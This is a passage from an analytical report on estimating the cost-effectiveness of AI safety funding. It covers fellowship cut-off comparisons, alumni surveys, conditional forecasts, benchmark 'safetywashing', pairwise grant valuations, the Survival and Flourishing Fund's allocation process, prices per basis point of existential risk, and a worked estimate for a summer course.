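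Bernard and colleagues suggest that the underestimates arose because the surveys missed some of the ways treatments helped and the statistical models pulled predictions towards the average person. Correlations between predicted and actual individual outcomes ranged from 0.02 to 0.92, but the index was no less biased when the correlation was higher. A measure can predict accurately who will do well in life even if the treatment affects almost nothing it includes.

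One proposal is to treat an index estimate as a reasonable lower bound. That makes sense for deworming, which probably also helps in ways the index doesn't measure. It's riskier for AI safety, where people dispute whether RLHF research had a large harmful effect in a way that few people were measuring.

Technology companies can check surrogates far more often. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Their companies run short experiments and want to know the effects months later. Most participants thought it rare for a change to help at first and do harm later, or the reverse. A review of 200 tests at Netflix found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

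The exceptions cluster in a few areas, including content quality. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Games that push players hard to spend money show a similar pattern, with revenue rising until the players leave.

If a project improves an early measure by using up something whose loss takes longer to show, such as trust, an analyst could treat this as a warning that the project may reduce long-run value even as the measure rises. For example, a safety organisation might double its output by lending its name to a company's weak safeguards. Facebook found its error because it kept the experiment going for two years, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment.

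### What AI safety lacks

An analyst can't fit a surrogate index for existential catastrophe, because the weights have to be estimated from past cases with data on both the early measures and the final outcome. None of those cases includes an existential catastrophe, so a regression would give every early measure a weight of zero.

Borrowing weights from another field, such as nuclear accidents, would require assuming that safety research reduces the danger from AI in the same way as the danger from that field, and the data couldn't test this. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions have no testable implications if no dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome. If Prentice's condition fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, as may be true of the future's value, the data can't rule out any effect size.

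Analysts can still use the method to predict a later intermediate goal instead of the final outcome. Fellowships have run for several years, so an analyst could estimate how strongly first-year results, such as a publication or a job offer, predict that someone will still be doing safety research four years later. The analyst could then weight the results of this year's fellows accordingly. The main worry would be that past and current fellows may not be comparable, since AI agents now do some of the work that beginners used to start with.

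Other tests also check parts of the chain:

| Test | What it checks | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants on either side of a cut-off | Whether a place in a programme leads to extra research careers | Whether those careers lower risk |
| Following up alumni | What participants do afterwards | What they would have done otherwise, except by their own account; whether their work lowers risk |
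| Conditional forecasts | How much risk forecasters associate with meeting or missing a goal | Whether they are right, and whether the goal causes the difference |
| Safety scores against general capability | Whether progress on a benchmark is more than progress in general ability | Whether a better score lowers risk |

### Applicants near the cut-off

If a fellowship ranks its applicants and takes the top 40, the people ranked 35th and 45th are probably very similar. Comparing what they do later gives a fair estimate of the fellowship's effect on them, for the same reason that comparing narrow wins with narrow losses in referendums gave good evidence on whether policies last.

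Suppose an analyst pools several years of applicants to a fellowship and finds 40 who just got in and 40 who just missed. Three years later, 24 of the first group and 16 of the second work in AI safety. Each place therefore added 0.2 researchers, although 60% of the fellows went into the field. At $25,000 a place, each extra researcher cost $125,000. If the analyst credited the fellowship with all 24 fellows who work in the field, the cost per researcher would seem to be about $42,000.

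Eighty people are too few to be confident of this, since the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about −1 to 41 points. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many applicants, and including people ranked further from the cutoff would make the two groups less alike. Fellowships could pool their records, or they could choose at random among applicants they rate about equally, which would rule out reviewers having moved their favourites above the cutoff.

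The result applies to borderline applicants, so it can help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places. It can't help a funder decide whether the fellowship should exist, because the best fellows may gain much more or much less than borderline ones.

Comparing fellows with rejected applicants can also mislead about the field as a whole. If the number of jobs is limited, fellows may get jobs that the rejected applicants would otherwise have got. The comparison would then show a large effect even though the number of safety researchers hadn't changed. An analyst can check for this displacement by asking whether employers struggle to fill posts. It is a particular concern for programmes that train beginners, because the surplus of applicants is growing.

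### Following up alumni

Many programmes don't keep rankings of rejected applicants, but they can usually find their alumni. In 2024 Arb Research, a consultancy, surveyed participants in AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor, and tracked what they did later. It estimated that 5% to 10% of participants had become safety researchers who wouldn't otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment.

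Where a programme's alumni now work is a matter of record, so an analyst can often look up those who don't reply to a survey. Suppose half of 100 alumni reply, and 80% of them work in AI safety. If only 20% of the others do, the true share is 50%, compared with the 80% that the replies alone would suggest.

It is much harder to establish what alumni would have done without the programme. Most can only guess, and people who enjoyed a programme may credit it with decisions they had nearly made already. Asking applicants about their plans before they know whether they got in would help, because their answers wouldn't depend on memory.

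A cut-off comparison can also show how far to trust these guesses. In the example above, 40% of the applicants who just missed a place entered the field anyway. If only 10% of those who just got in believe they would have entered it without the fellowship, the survey overstates the fellowship's effect. Other programmes without records of their rejected applicants could lower their own survey estimates accordingly, as long as their participants are similar.

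### Asking forecasters

Neither method extends to existential risk. For that, an analyst can ask forecasters for the probability of catastrophe if a goal is met and the probability if it isn't. The difference between the two looks like a conversion rate.

The most developed version comes from *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) and asked which events would most change their minds about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how high the extinction risk would be if it did or didn't happen.

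McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that its answer was expected to remove. The top question in their comparison, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.3%. For comparison, they also scored popular questions from forecasting websites, two of which resemble things funders pay for. A question about success in "superalignment", or controlling AI much more capable than people, scored 0.28%, and one about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%.

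A goal can be valuable despite a low score, because the score also depends on how likely the event is. A treaty that would halve the risk but has almost no chance of adoption scores low, since forecasters don't expect to learn much from its failure. A campaign for the treaty could still be well worth funding if it could raise that chance. A funder therefore needs the two conditional probabilities themselves. In a very small sample, experts also seemed to learn more from questions about alignment than superforecasters did, so the implied value of alignment research may depend on whom a funder asks.

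A bigger problem is that the difference between the two probabilities needn't be an effect of the goal. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require their links to be causal. Suppose that governments are more likely to pass a testing law in a world where AI has already shown itself to be dangerous. The numbers here are invented:

| | Alarming world | Calm world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
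| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 10% |
| Risk without the law | 20% | 5% |
| Risk with the law | 18% | 4.5% |

The law lowers the risk by a tenth in both worlds, or about one percentage point on average. But most of the worlds where the law passes are alarming ones, so a careful forecaster would put the risk at 14.2% if the law passes and 7.4% if it doesn't. A funder who compared these two forecasts to estimate the law's effect would wrongly conclude that it nearly doubles the risk.

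The analyst can reduce this problem by asking forecasters to imagine that the vote is tied and a coin toss decides it, so that the result gives them no information about other conditions in the world. But forecasters will find this harder to picture, and nobody can ever score their answers.

Small effects are also hard to estimate. The testing law in the earlier example removed 0.2 percentage points of risk if regulators enforced it. McCaslin and colleagues' forecasters spent no more than a minute on some of their answers, and few people can tell a 10% risk from a 9.8% risk in that time, or perhaps in any amount of time. The effect of a single fellowship, a few microdooms, is thousands of times smaller than one percentage point. An analyst would have to ask about something much larger, such as doubling the whole field, and divide the answer, which has the same difficulties as the doubling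 method.

Forecasts about nearer events are easier to check. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if language models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

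Forecasters later predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. Forecasters also estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. The trial is good evidence about who can predict laboratory results, but much weaker evidence about whether that estimate is right. An analyst who relies on superforecasters for the estimate is assuming that their skill at predicting laboratory results extends to predicting outbreaks.

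### Safety scores and general ability

A better score on a safety benchmark, a standard test of some kind of good behaviour in AI models, is a tempting intermediate goal for research. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared such scores with general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both general capabilities and the amount of computing power used in training. A company could therefore engage in "safetywashing" by presenting an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety.

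If a benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, ability statistically accounts for 81% of the variation in scores. Suppose a company's old model scored 60 and its new one scores 75. If the usual relationship between ability and scores predicts 73 for a model this capable, the company can credit at most 2 of the 15 points to its safety research.

The other 13 points may still be worth having, since a model that knows more and so gives fewer false answers is useful, and in some ways safer. But companies will build more capable models with or without a safety grant, so the counterfactual effect of funding those points is close to zero. More capable models may also be more dangerous in ways the benchmark doesn't test. The score and the risk would then rise together, much as the CAST drugs improved patients' heart rhythms but increased deaths.

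*Safetywashing* proposes that safety research should aim at goals that experiments can separate from general progress. One way to do this is to hold the model fixed, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments with automated researchers, so that a bigger model can't explain the gains. But a method that raises the score on one benchmark may not work on other tests of the same behaviour, so a low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a benchmark a good surrogate, even for the behaviour it is named after. Before paying for a better score, a funder should at least ask for results on a second test of that behaviour that the researchers didn't use while developing the method.

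## Ranking options without a full conversion

A funder choosing between two fellowships that cost the same only needs to know which is better. If the costs differ, a ranking isn't enough. In 2018 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $1,145,000 for AI safety research at UC Berkeley and $100,000 to AI Impacts, a small research group. Someone who prefers the Berkeley grant still has to decide whether it was worth more than 11 times as much as the AI Impacts grant. A funder who could keep the money for next year also needs a standard for whether either grant is good enough.

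Some choices need very little analysis. If one course costs more than another and trains fewer people of the same kind, a funder can reject it without knowing what a researcher is worth, as long as more researchers are better than fewer. Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* also recommends checking whether an organisation is absurdly inefficient or isn't doing anything. For harder choices, funders use shortcuts to avoid estimating existential risk project by project. These shortcuts still contain a conversion rate, though usually nobody has written it down.

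### Comparing projects in pairs

Few people can say how many basis points of risk a grant removed, but they may find it easier to say that it was worth about three times as much as another grant. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (Sempere, 2021) describes a small web application that shows the user two items at a time and asks how many times more valuable one is than the other. A sorting procedure picks the pairs, so 15 items need at most about 45 comparisons instead of all 105.

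Pairwise comparisons of value often conflict. Suppose a judge says that A is twice as valuable as B, B is 10 times as valuable as C, and A is 100 times as valuable as C. The first two comparisons imply that A is only 20 times as valuable as C. Comparing everything with one fixed item would be simpler, but it would hide such conflicts, and the results might depend on which item the analyst picked.

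A commenter on a later experiment suggested fitting the answers to one scale by least squares, using logarithms:

*choose the values v that minimise Σ (log vᵢ − log vⱼ − log rᵢⱼ)²*

Here *rᵢⱼ* is how many times more valuable the judge said item *i* was than item *j*. If C is worth 1, this makes B worth 17 and A worth 58, and each of the judge's three answers then differs from the fitted ratio by a factor of about 1.7. Sempere's own method multiplies the ratios along each chain of comparisons that leads steadily down from an item to the reference item, then takes the geometric mean of the products. For A, the chains give 100 and 20, so A is worth about 45. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) takes a more formal statistical approach to the same problem. No fitting method can identify which of the judge's answers was wrong.

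### Two experiments with experts

In Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers each spent an hour or two using an app to value 15 pieces of writing, from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They put the works in broadly the same order but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one work was than another. Depending on the researcher, the top work was worth between about 130,000 and about 4 trillion times as much as the bottom one.

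Judges also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step answers implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly. Gavin Leech paid particular attention to consistency, yet the ratio between two works was 10 using one set of his comparisons and 50,000 using another.

One commenter thought it was easy to defend valuing the book *Superintelligence* 11 powers of ten above a certain wiki stub, reasoning that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, covered an issue 1,000 times as important, and made 1,000 times as many new points. That ratio may be right, but multiplying readers, importance, and novelty is a conversion model, and a judge who gives only the final ratio leaves the model out. Another commenter had very little intuition about such ratios, because most of the value of research depends on whether something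 specific happens, such as a funder making a better decision after reading it.

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) then tried the approach on nine grants. Sempere again asked six people whose judgement he trusted, at least four of whom had also valued the research works. They gave ranges for how much good each grant had done compared with what would have happened without it. Most used both the app and a tree, in which they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and the reference grants with a year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

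In many cases, a judge's two 90% ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. For example, the app might have given 10 to 100 and the tree 500 to 1,000. About a month later, the judges discussed the grants for an hour (one only read the notes), and each then divided roughly 100 points among the grants. This time they mostly agreed, but only loosely. For one grant, all six ranges included 48 to 54, but the narrowest ran from 48 to 90, another from −16 to 54, and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000. A range that wide would overlap with almost any other.

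The judges may have converged because they learned from one another or because of social pressure. Sempere considers their agreement a weak sign of accuracy and suggests asking a separate group to value the same grants independently. Earlier, he had trouble combining the answers from the app because some projects may have done harm, and a geometric mean doesn't work with negative values.

Before the discussion, one judge gave 71 of the 100 points to a grant for research on the global politics of AI by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford. That was 3.3 times as many as the judge gave the runner-up, a scholarship for two students. The ratio implies an exchange rate between policy research and training researchers, although the judge never had to state one.

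One absolute figure is enough to convert a whole scale of this kind into existential risk. Sempere asked some judges how much a year of Christiano's work lowers the risk, and one answered 0.03%. If that means percentage points, the year's work removes 300 microdooms, and a grant worth a tenth of that removed 30. The answer also implies that Christiano is 300 times as productive as an average researcher who removes 1 microdoom a year. The judge may well believe that, but would probably want to think about the ratio before endorsing it.

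For contrast, Sempere wrote out one way GovAI might lower risk. He gave a 12% chance that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most things people can) arrives before 2030, a 30% chance that it is then built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it in that case. He also assumed that GovAI raises the chance of this going well from 50% to 55%. He reports a reduction of 8.1 basis points, but his inputs multiply to about 16. He seems to have multiplied by the initial 50% as well. When he used ranges instead of single numbers and a new guess for GovAI's effect, he got 52 basis points. Because the steps are written down, a reader can catch the slip and argue with the five-point improvement, which isn't possible with a score of 71 out of 100.

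Sempere concluded that relative values suit smaller decisions and explicit models suit weightier ones. The experiment took an estimated 20 to 40 hours, or three to five hours per grant, so a funder could evaluate many grants this way. He also reports the argument that relative values stay the same when estimates of the size of the future change. This is true when both projects prevent extinction, but if one prevents extinction and the other helps people this decade, a larger future changes the ratio between them.

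### Stating a value for every extra dollar

A funder can't work out how large two grants should be from a ratio between the whole grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn, therefore asks its evaluators for a marginal value curve for each applicant. The curve shows how much good another dollar would do once the applicant has received a given amount.

The table shows a simplified case with invented numbers. Two evaluators have $600,000 to give to three applicants in steps of $100,000.

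| Applicant and evaluator | Value of first $100,000 | Value of second | Value of third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, evaluator A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Laboratory, evaluator B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Campaign, evaluator A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Campaign, evaluator B | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Course, evaluator A | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Course, evaluator B | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If the evaluators take turns and each picks what they consider the best use of the next $100,000, A chooses the laboratory twice and then the course, while B chooses the campaign three times. The campaign gets half the money even though A thinks it is nearly worthless. If a computer instead averages the two sets of curves and picks the six highest values, each applicant gets $200,000.

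The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) used turn-taking, and acknowledged that this method favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone likes. That makes sense if the best projects are hard to recognise, since one expert may see what the others miss. It is more dangerous if projects can backfire, because the one enthusiast may have missed a risk that the others noticed.

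Twelve evaluators took part in 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the fund also created an artificial evaluator from the average of everyone's curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. Of the $756,000 recommended for GovAI, $431,000 came from this average and nothing from the six evaluators on the main track. PIBBSS, a research organisation, was the opposite case. Three evaluators on a track about freedom accounted for $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000, and the average contributed nothing. (A zero doesn't prove that an evaluator thought the applicant worthless, since others may already have given it enough.)

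The fund recommended $34.33 million that year, after expecting to recommend $10 million to $20 million. The three freedom evaluators accounted for $13.99 million, or 41%, compared with a planned $2 million to $4 million. Tallinn also specifies curves for how far he wants to defer to each evaluator, and he can adjust the final amounts. So the result also depends on how he values the evaluators.

About $9.7 million of the total was in pledges to match other people's donations. The algorithm boosted applicants who accepted such pledges, to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. That boost is too large if the outside donors would have given anyway, or would have given to something equally good.

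The curves extend past the available budget, so they also show what evaluators would fund next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists these recommendations for other donors.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Of that, it set aside $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with separate evaluators. The evaluators therefore don't have to compare an animal charity with an AI laboratory, but deciding how much each cause should get still requires a view about the causes' relative value.

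### Three questions behind one price

In the version of the example that averages the curves, the last $100,000 has a value of 3. This is the funding bar, and any use of money worth less gets nothing. An analyst can also set a bar in advance as a maximum price per basis point of existential risk reduction. Proposed maximums range from about $5 million to more than $70 billion. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* attributes some of the confusion to people answering three different questions.

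A one-basis-point risk of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths among people alive now. If each person who died would lose 40 years of life, and a year of life is worth $50,000 to $100,000, removing that risk is worth $1.6 trillion to $3.2 trillion.

For a funder who counts only people alive now, any price below about $4 billion would beat global health spending, going by the earlier comparison with malaria nets.

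A funder who has already decided to spend a fixed budget on existential risk needs to know how much it costs to reduce that risk through the best available projects. Paying $4 billion for a one-basis-point reduction would be a terrible deal if other projects could achieve it for $10 million. Sempere compares this to buying headphones. He estimated that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but paying that much would have been silly because he could get an excellent pair for under $500.

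| Price per basis point | Source and date | Question it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $70 billion | Sempere, 2021 | What would beat global health spending? |
| $20 billion | Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, 2021 | What would beat global health spending? |
| $3.5 billion | A forum user, 2021 | What would beat global health spending? |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Linch Zhang, 2021 | What should funders pay, given their money and options? |
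| $5.4 million | Sempere, a few years before he posted it in 2026 | What price would let existing funds remove all the risk? |

The highest price in the table is about 13,000 times the lowest. The three prices based on global health differ by a factor of 20, and the two in the last rows differ by a factor of at most 185. Grouping the prices by question therefore removes much of the spread, though people answering similar questions still disagree a good deal.

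Cotra's figure comes from an interview, where she mentioned $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. The estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, which Open Philanthropy had studied to see whether work on the long-run future could absorb a very large budget. She called the estimate conservative and thought work on AI was more cost-effective. At that rate, saving people alive now costs $25,000 each, about five times as much as with nets, so the project is more cost-effective than nets only if future people also count. If the figure were used as a ceiling for AI safety grants, almost any grant would pass.

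Zhang worked backwards from a project that funders had moved from rejecting to accepting. He was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point, leaned towards paying $300 million if a grant was urgent, and leaned slightly against paying $1 billion. He also expected more money to arrive later, which justifies a higher price. In 2022 he added that the numbers were not at all robust, and he worried about people basing large decisions on them.

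Sempere had already multiplied Zhang's price by his own estimate of GovAI's effect, and concluded that funders should be prepared to pay $7.2 billion to $72 billion for it. At his later threshold of $5.4 million, the same reduction would justify spending about $390 million.

That bar comes from dividing the money available for existential risk by the total risk. Sempere assumed that funders had $3 billion to $15 billion and that the risk was 7% to 30%. With $9 billion and a 17% risk, for example, funders could pay about $5.3 million for each of 1,700 basis points and remove the whole risk. He calls this an ambitious price, and thinks funders should be eager to fund any project that reduces risk for less.

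This is a price funders would like to pay, but the calculation doesn't show that any projects are available at that price. The price also rises if new donors arrive. If no projects are that cheap, funders have to pay more per basis point and will remove less risk. At Zhang's prices, $9 billion would remove only 9 to 90 basis points of risk.

His benchmark for ordinary safety research was $7.4 million per basis point, based on the mean risk removed per dollar. By the same measure, the ambitious bar is about $3.5 million, not $5.4 million, so on his own numbers ordinary safety research costs about twice what the bar allows.

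Whether this report's two invented examples pass depends on which bar is used. The fellowship costs $50 million per basis point and the testing campaign $11 million. Both pass at Zhang's prices but fail Sempere's ambitious bar.

A funder can also quickly reject hopeless projects by setting a very high maximum price for reducing risk. Sempere imagined the largest effort humanity could realistically make, in which 10 million to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. The median cost was about $3 billion per basis point. If a project costs more than that per basis point, even an effort on that scale couldn't eliminate the risk at the project's price, which suggests that the project is grossly inefficient.

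Applying any of these bars requires an estimate of how many basis points a project removes, which is the conversion the funder had hoped to avoid. A funder could instead compare a proposal with another project, such as one more place on the MATS training programme. Sempere considered using the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small AI safety grants, as the benchmark, but thought its value varied too much from year to year. Safety research is a steadier benchmark, although it would change suddenly if a billionaire funded all the good projects.

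### Scoring rubrics and expert judgement

Some charity evaluators use a rubric, a checklist on which each project gets points for various qualities. Rubrics take little time to use, make every evaluator consider the same things, and let applicants see where their proposals lost points. A rubric may be all a funder needs to decide which of several hundred small applications deserve a closer look.

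A total score can mislead a funder who treats it as a measure of value. Suppose a rubric gives 1 to 5 points each for the size of the problem, the chance of success, and how unlikely the work is to happen without the grant, with each extra point representing a threefold improvement. A project scoring 5, 5 and 5 beats one scoring 4, 4 and 4 by only 15 points to 12, but is worth 27 times as much. A project scoring 5, 5 and 1 gets 11 points, only one fewer than the second project, even if the 1 means that the work would certainly go ahead anyway and the grant would achieve nothing.

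The funder could fix this by multiplying the factors and allowing zeros. The rubric would then be a rough cost-effectiveness model, and the definitions of the points would set its conversion rates. An ordinary rubric also has conversion rates, because adding the scores makes one more point for size worth the same as one more point for chance of success in every project.

Most grant evaluators rely on plain expert judgement. An experienced grantmaker may know that an applicant finishes what she starts, or that two teams are about to do the same work, and few models account for either. Judgement is also fast. Sempere says the Long-Term Future Fund tends to spend around an hour on a grant, and he doesn't expect estimation tools to replace individual judgement soon. His experiments give some support to experts' rankings, since the six researchers ranked the 15 works similarly, but very little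 support to their estimates of how much better one thing is than another.

The choice of expert can also determine what kind of work gets money. A commenter who analysed *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* found that someone who valued one policy project highly usually valued others highly too, and that the same was true of outreach and technical research. The commenter took this as reassurance that the answers meant something, but did not assume they were correct. Given this pattern, a funder that hires a grantmaker who favours policy has already decided a good part of its budget.

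Copying another funder's decisions leaves the same problem to that funder, who may have different beliefs or legal limits and may have spent only an hour on the question. If two funders each take the other's hesitation as a bad sign, a good project can go unfunded even though neither has found anything wrong with it.

An analyst can uncover an expert's implicit exchange rate between goals by asking about trades. If an extra researcher costs $125,000, as in the earlier fellowship comparison, the testing campaign's $2 million would pay for 16. An expert who prefers the campaign thinks raising the bill's chance of passing from 20% to 23% is worth more than 16 additional researchers. If the same expert chose five additional researchers over an equally promising campaign last year, either the circumstances have changed or one of the decisions was a mistake.

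## A worked estimate for a one-million-dollar grant

Suppose a funder has $1 million for a course like MLSS, the Center for AI Safety's summer course for undergraduates. An estimate for this grant can rely mostly on published inputs, unlike those for the fellowship and the testing campaign in the earlier examples. But two published methods of converting research into lower risk still give results that differ by a factor of 27.

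### From dollars to research years

In the Center's model, MLSS produced 19 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per million dollars. The figures in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* imply about 55 students at roughly $6,000 each, so each student accounts for about 0.12 QARYs, or 230 hours of standard research. Woodside (2022), who managed the course, reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that 63 students graduated in summer 2022. He planned follow-up surveys to learn about the course's longer-run effects.

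A million dollars would pay for about 170 students. Almost all of the MLSS budget ($325,000 of $330,000) varies with the number of students, so the cost per student would stay about the same as the course grew. The benefit per student might fall, because the organisers would have to accept applicants they would otherwise have turned down. Using 19 QARYs for the whole million assumes that the extra students are as good as the original 55. The Center has since replaced MLSS with Intro to ML Safety, which it expected to be more cost-effective.

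### From research years to lower risk

The higher of the two conversion rates comes from the logarithmic returns curve with its original field of 350 people, which credits one more career with 49 microdooms. If a career lasts ten years, which is purely an assumption, each year removes 4.9:

*19 × 4.9 = 93 microdooms, or $1.1 million per basis point*

The lower rate uses the inputs in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. Each input is a wide range, so a reasonable middle value is the geometric midpoint, the square root of the low end times the high end. The midpoints are 0.14 percentage points (14 basis points) of risk removed by the field so far, 1,730 people, and 4.6 years of work each:

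*1,400 microdooms ÷ (1,730 × 4.6) = 0.18 microdooms per person-year*

*19 × 0.18 = 3.4 microdooms, or $29 million per basis point*

At the high rate, each of the 170 student places on the course has about a one in 1.8 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, compared with one in 50 million at the low rate. Few people could choose between these numbers by intuition, so it is more useful to examine why they differ.

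| Assumption | High rate | Low rate | Effect on the high rate relative to the low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by the field so far | 10 percentage points | 0.14 percentage points | 72 times higher |
| People in the field | 350 | 1,730 | 4.9 times higher |
| Years of work per person | 10 | 4.6 | 2.2 times lower |
| Whose effect the rate measures | The next person | The average person | 5.9 times lower |

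The disagreement is mostly about what the field has already achieved. Someone who doesn't believe that 350 people removed ten percentage points of existential risk should not use the high rate, even if 49 microdooms seems reasonable for a whole career.

The last row understates the disagreement. If the low rate also measured the effect of adding one more person, on the same kind of curve, it would be about seven times lower. The course would then cost about $220 million per basis point, and the two rates would differ by a factor of about 200.

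The labour figures behind the low rate are fairly robust. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts growth on the technical side of the field at 21% a year. If the whole field had always grown at that rate and now had 1,100 people, it would have done about 1,100 ÷ ln 1.21, or 5,800, person-years of work, compared with the 7,900 implied by the midpoints. Using 5,800 lowers the cost from $29 million to $21 million, a small change by the standards of this subject.

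### Two kinds of research year

Both calculations multiply QARYs by a rate per year of work in the field, but a QARY is not the same unit as a year of work. Under the Center's weights, a year of work counts as many QARYs for some people and none for others, such as policy staff.

If an average person-year in the field is worth 5 QARYs, the grant buys 3.8 person-years, and the cost per basis point rises fivefold, to $5.4 million at the high rate and about $150 million at the low one. If an average person-year is worth half a QARY, both costs halve. An analyst could estimate the average QARYs per person-year by applying the Center's weights to a sample of people in the field.

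The high rate has a second mismatch, because it doesn't discount future years. The Center discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so the 19 QARYs are already in present terms, but the high rate divides 49 microdooms by ten undiscounted years. At a 20% discount, ten years of work starting today are worth about four present years, so each present year is worth 12 microdooms instead of 4.9. The grant would then remove about 230 microdooms instead of 93. This correction makes the course look better, and the previous one may make it look worse, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

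### Value and possible harm

Removing one microdoom raises Surviving by one in a million. Multiplying the grant's total increase in Surviving by Flourishing gives its value as a share of the best feasible future, which MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse define as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. With Flourishing at 0.1, the grant adds 9.3 millionths of that future's value at the high rate and 0.34 millionths at the low rate. If we count only people alive now, the grant saves about 740,000 expected lives at the high rate ($1.30 each) and 27,000 at the low rate ($37 each).

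The course could also do harm, for instance by teaching machine learning to students who go on to make AI more capable. As in the student's calculator, a 10% chance that the course does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good reduces the expected benefit by a fifth.

| | High rate | Low rate |
|---|---|---|
| QARYs bought | 19 | 19 |
| Microdooms per QARY | 4.9 | 0.18 |
| Microdooms removed | 93 | 3.4 |
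| Cost per basis point | $1.1 million | $29 million |
| Value added, in millionths of the best feasible future | 9.3 | 0.34 |
| Value added after allowing for harm | 7.4 | 0.27 |
| Cost per basis point after allowing for harm | $1.3 million | $37 million |

### Does the grant clear the bar?

Sempere's ambitious funding bar is $5.4 million per basis point, and his median price for ordinary safety research is $27 million per basis point. At the high rate, the course costs less per basis point than either figure, with or without the allowance for harm. At the low rate, it costs more than five times the ambitious bar.

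Before the allowance for harm, the low rate also puts the course at almost exactly the price of ordinary safety research, $29 million against $27 million. An analyst might take this as a sign that the estimate is about right. But the low rate and the $27 million come from the same guesses about the field:

*price of ordinary research = cost of a person-year × person-years so far ÷ risk removed so far*

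*price of the course = cost of a QARY × person-years so far ÷ risk removed so far*

Dividing one estimate by the other cancels everything except the two costs. The course produces a QARY for about $53,000, and the midpoint of Sempere's range for a person-year is about $102,000. The course should therefore cost about half as much per research year as ordinary research, whether the field has removed two percentage points of risk or almost none. The comparison tests only whether the course supplies research years cheaply, and it depends on treating a QARY as a person-year.

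The two prices are also calculated differently, which makes them look nearly equal. The $27 million for ordinary research is the median of Sempere's simulation, while the $29 million uses geometric midpoints. Midpoints would put ordinary research at about $57 million. The simulation's figure is probably lower because Sempere fits beta distributions to probabilities, and the median of a beta distribution can be well above the geometric midpoint.

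Measured by mean risk removed per dollar, which suits a funder with a fixed budget, ordinary research costs $7.4 million per basis point. The course costs roughly $4 million per basis point, against an ambitious bar of $3.5 million by the same measure, so it still narrowly fails at the low rate.

Even if the course passes a bar, another programme may be a better use of the money. On the Center's figures, undergraduate research stipends produce 340 QARYs per million dollars, 18 times as many as MLSS. At the low conversion rate, stipends would cost about $1.6 million per basis point and easily pass the ambitious bar. The Center modelled a stipend programme of only $50,000, so a larger one might not be able to use a million dollars as well. But a funder who moved even part of the grant to stipends could gain a lot without settling which conversion rate is right.

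### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and includes the allowance for harm only in the last row. The order depends on the ranges, which are judgements.

| Input | Range | Cost per basis point, high rate | Cost per basis point, low rate | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by the field so far | 0.01 to 2 percentage points | Not varied | $2.1 million to $420 million | 200 |
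| Size of the field | 350 to 10,000 people | $1.1 million to $31 million | $5.9 million to $170 million | 29 |
| Research discount rate | 0% to 30% a year | $0.2 million to $3.1 million | $4.9 million to $86 million | 17 |
| QARYs in an average person-year | 0.5 to 5 | $0.5 million to $5.4 million | $15 million to $150 million | 10 |
| Flourishing | 0.01 to 0.1 | No change | No change | 10, in final value only |
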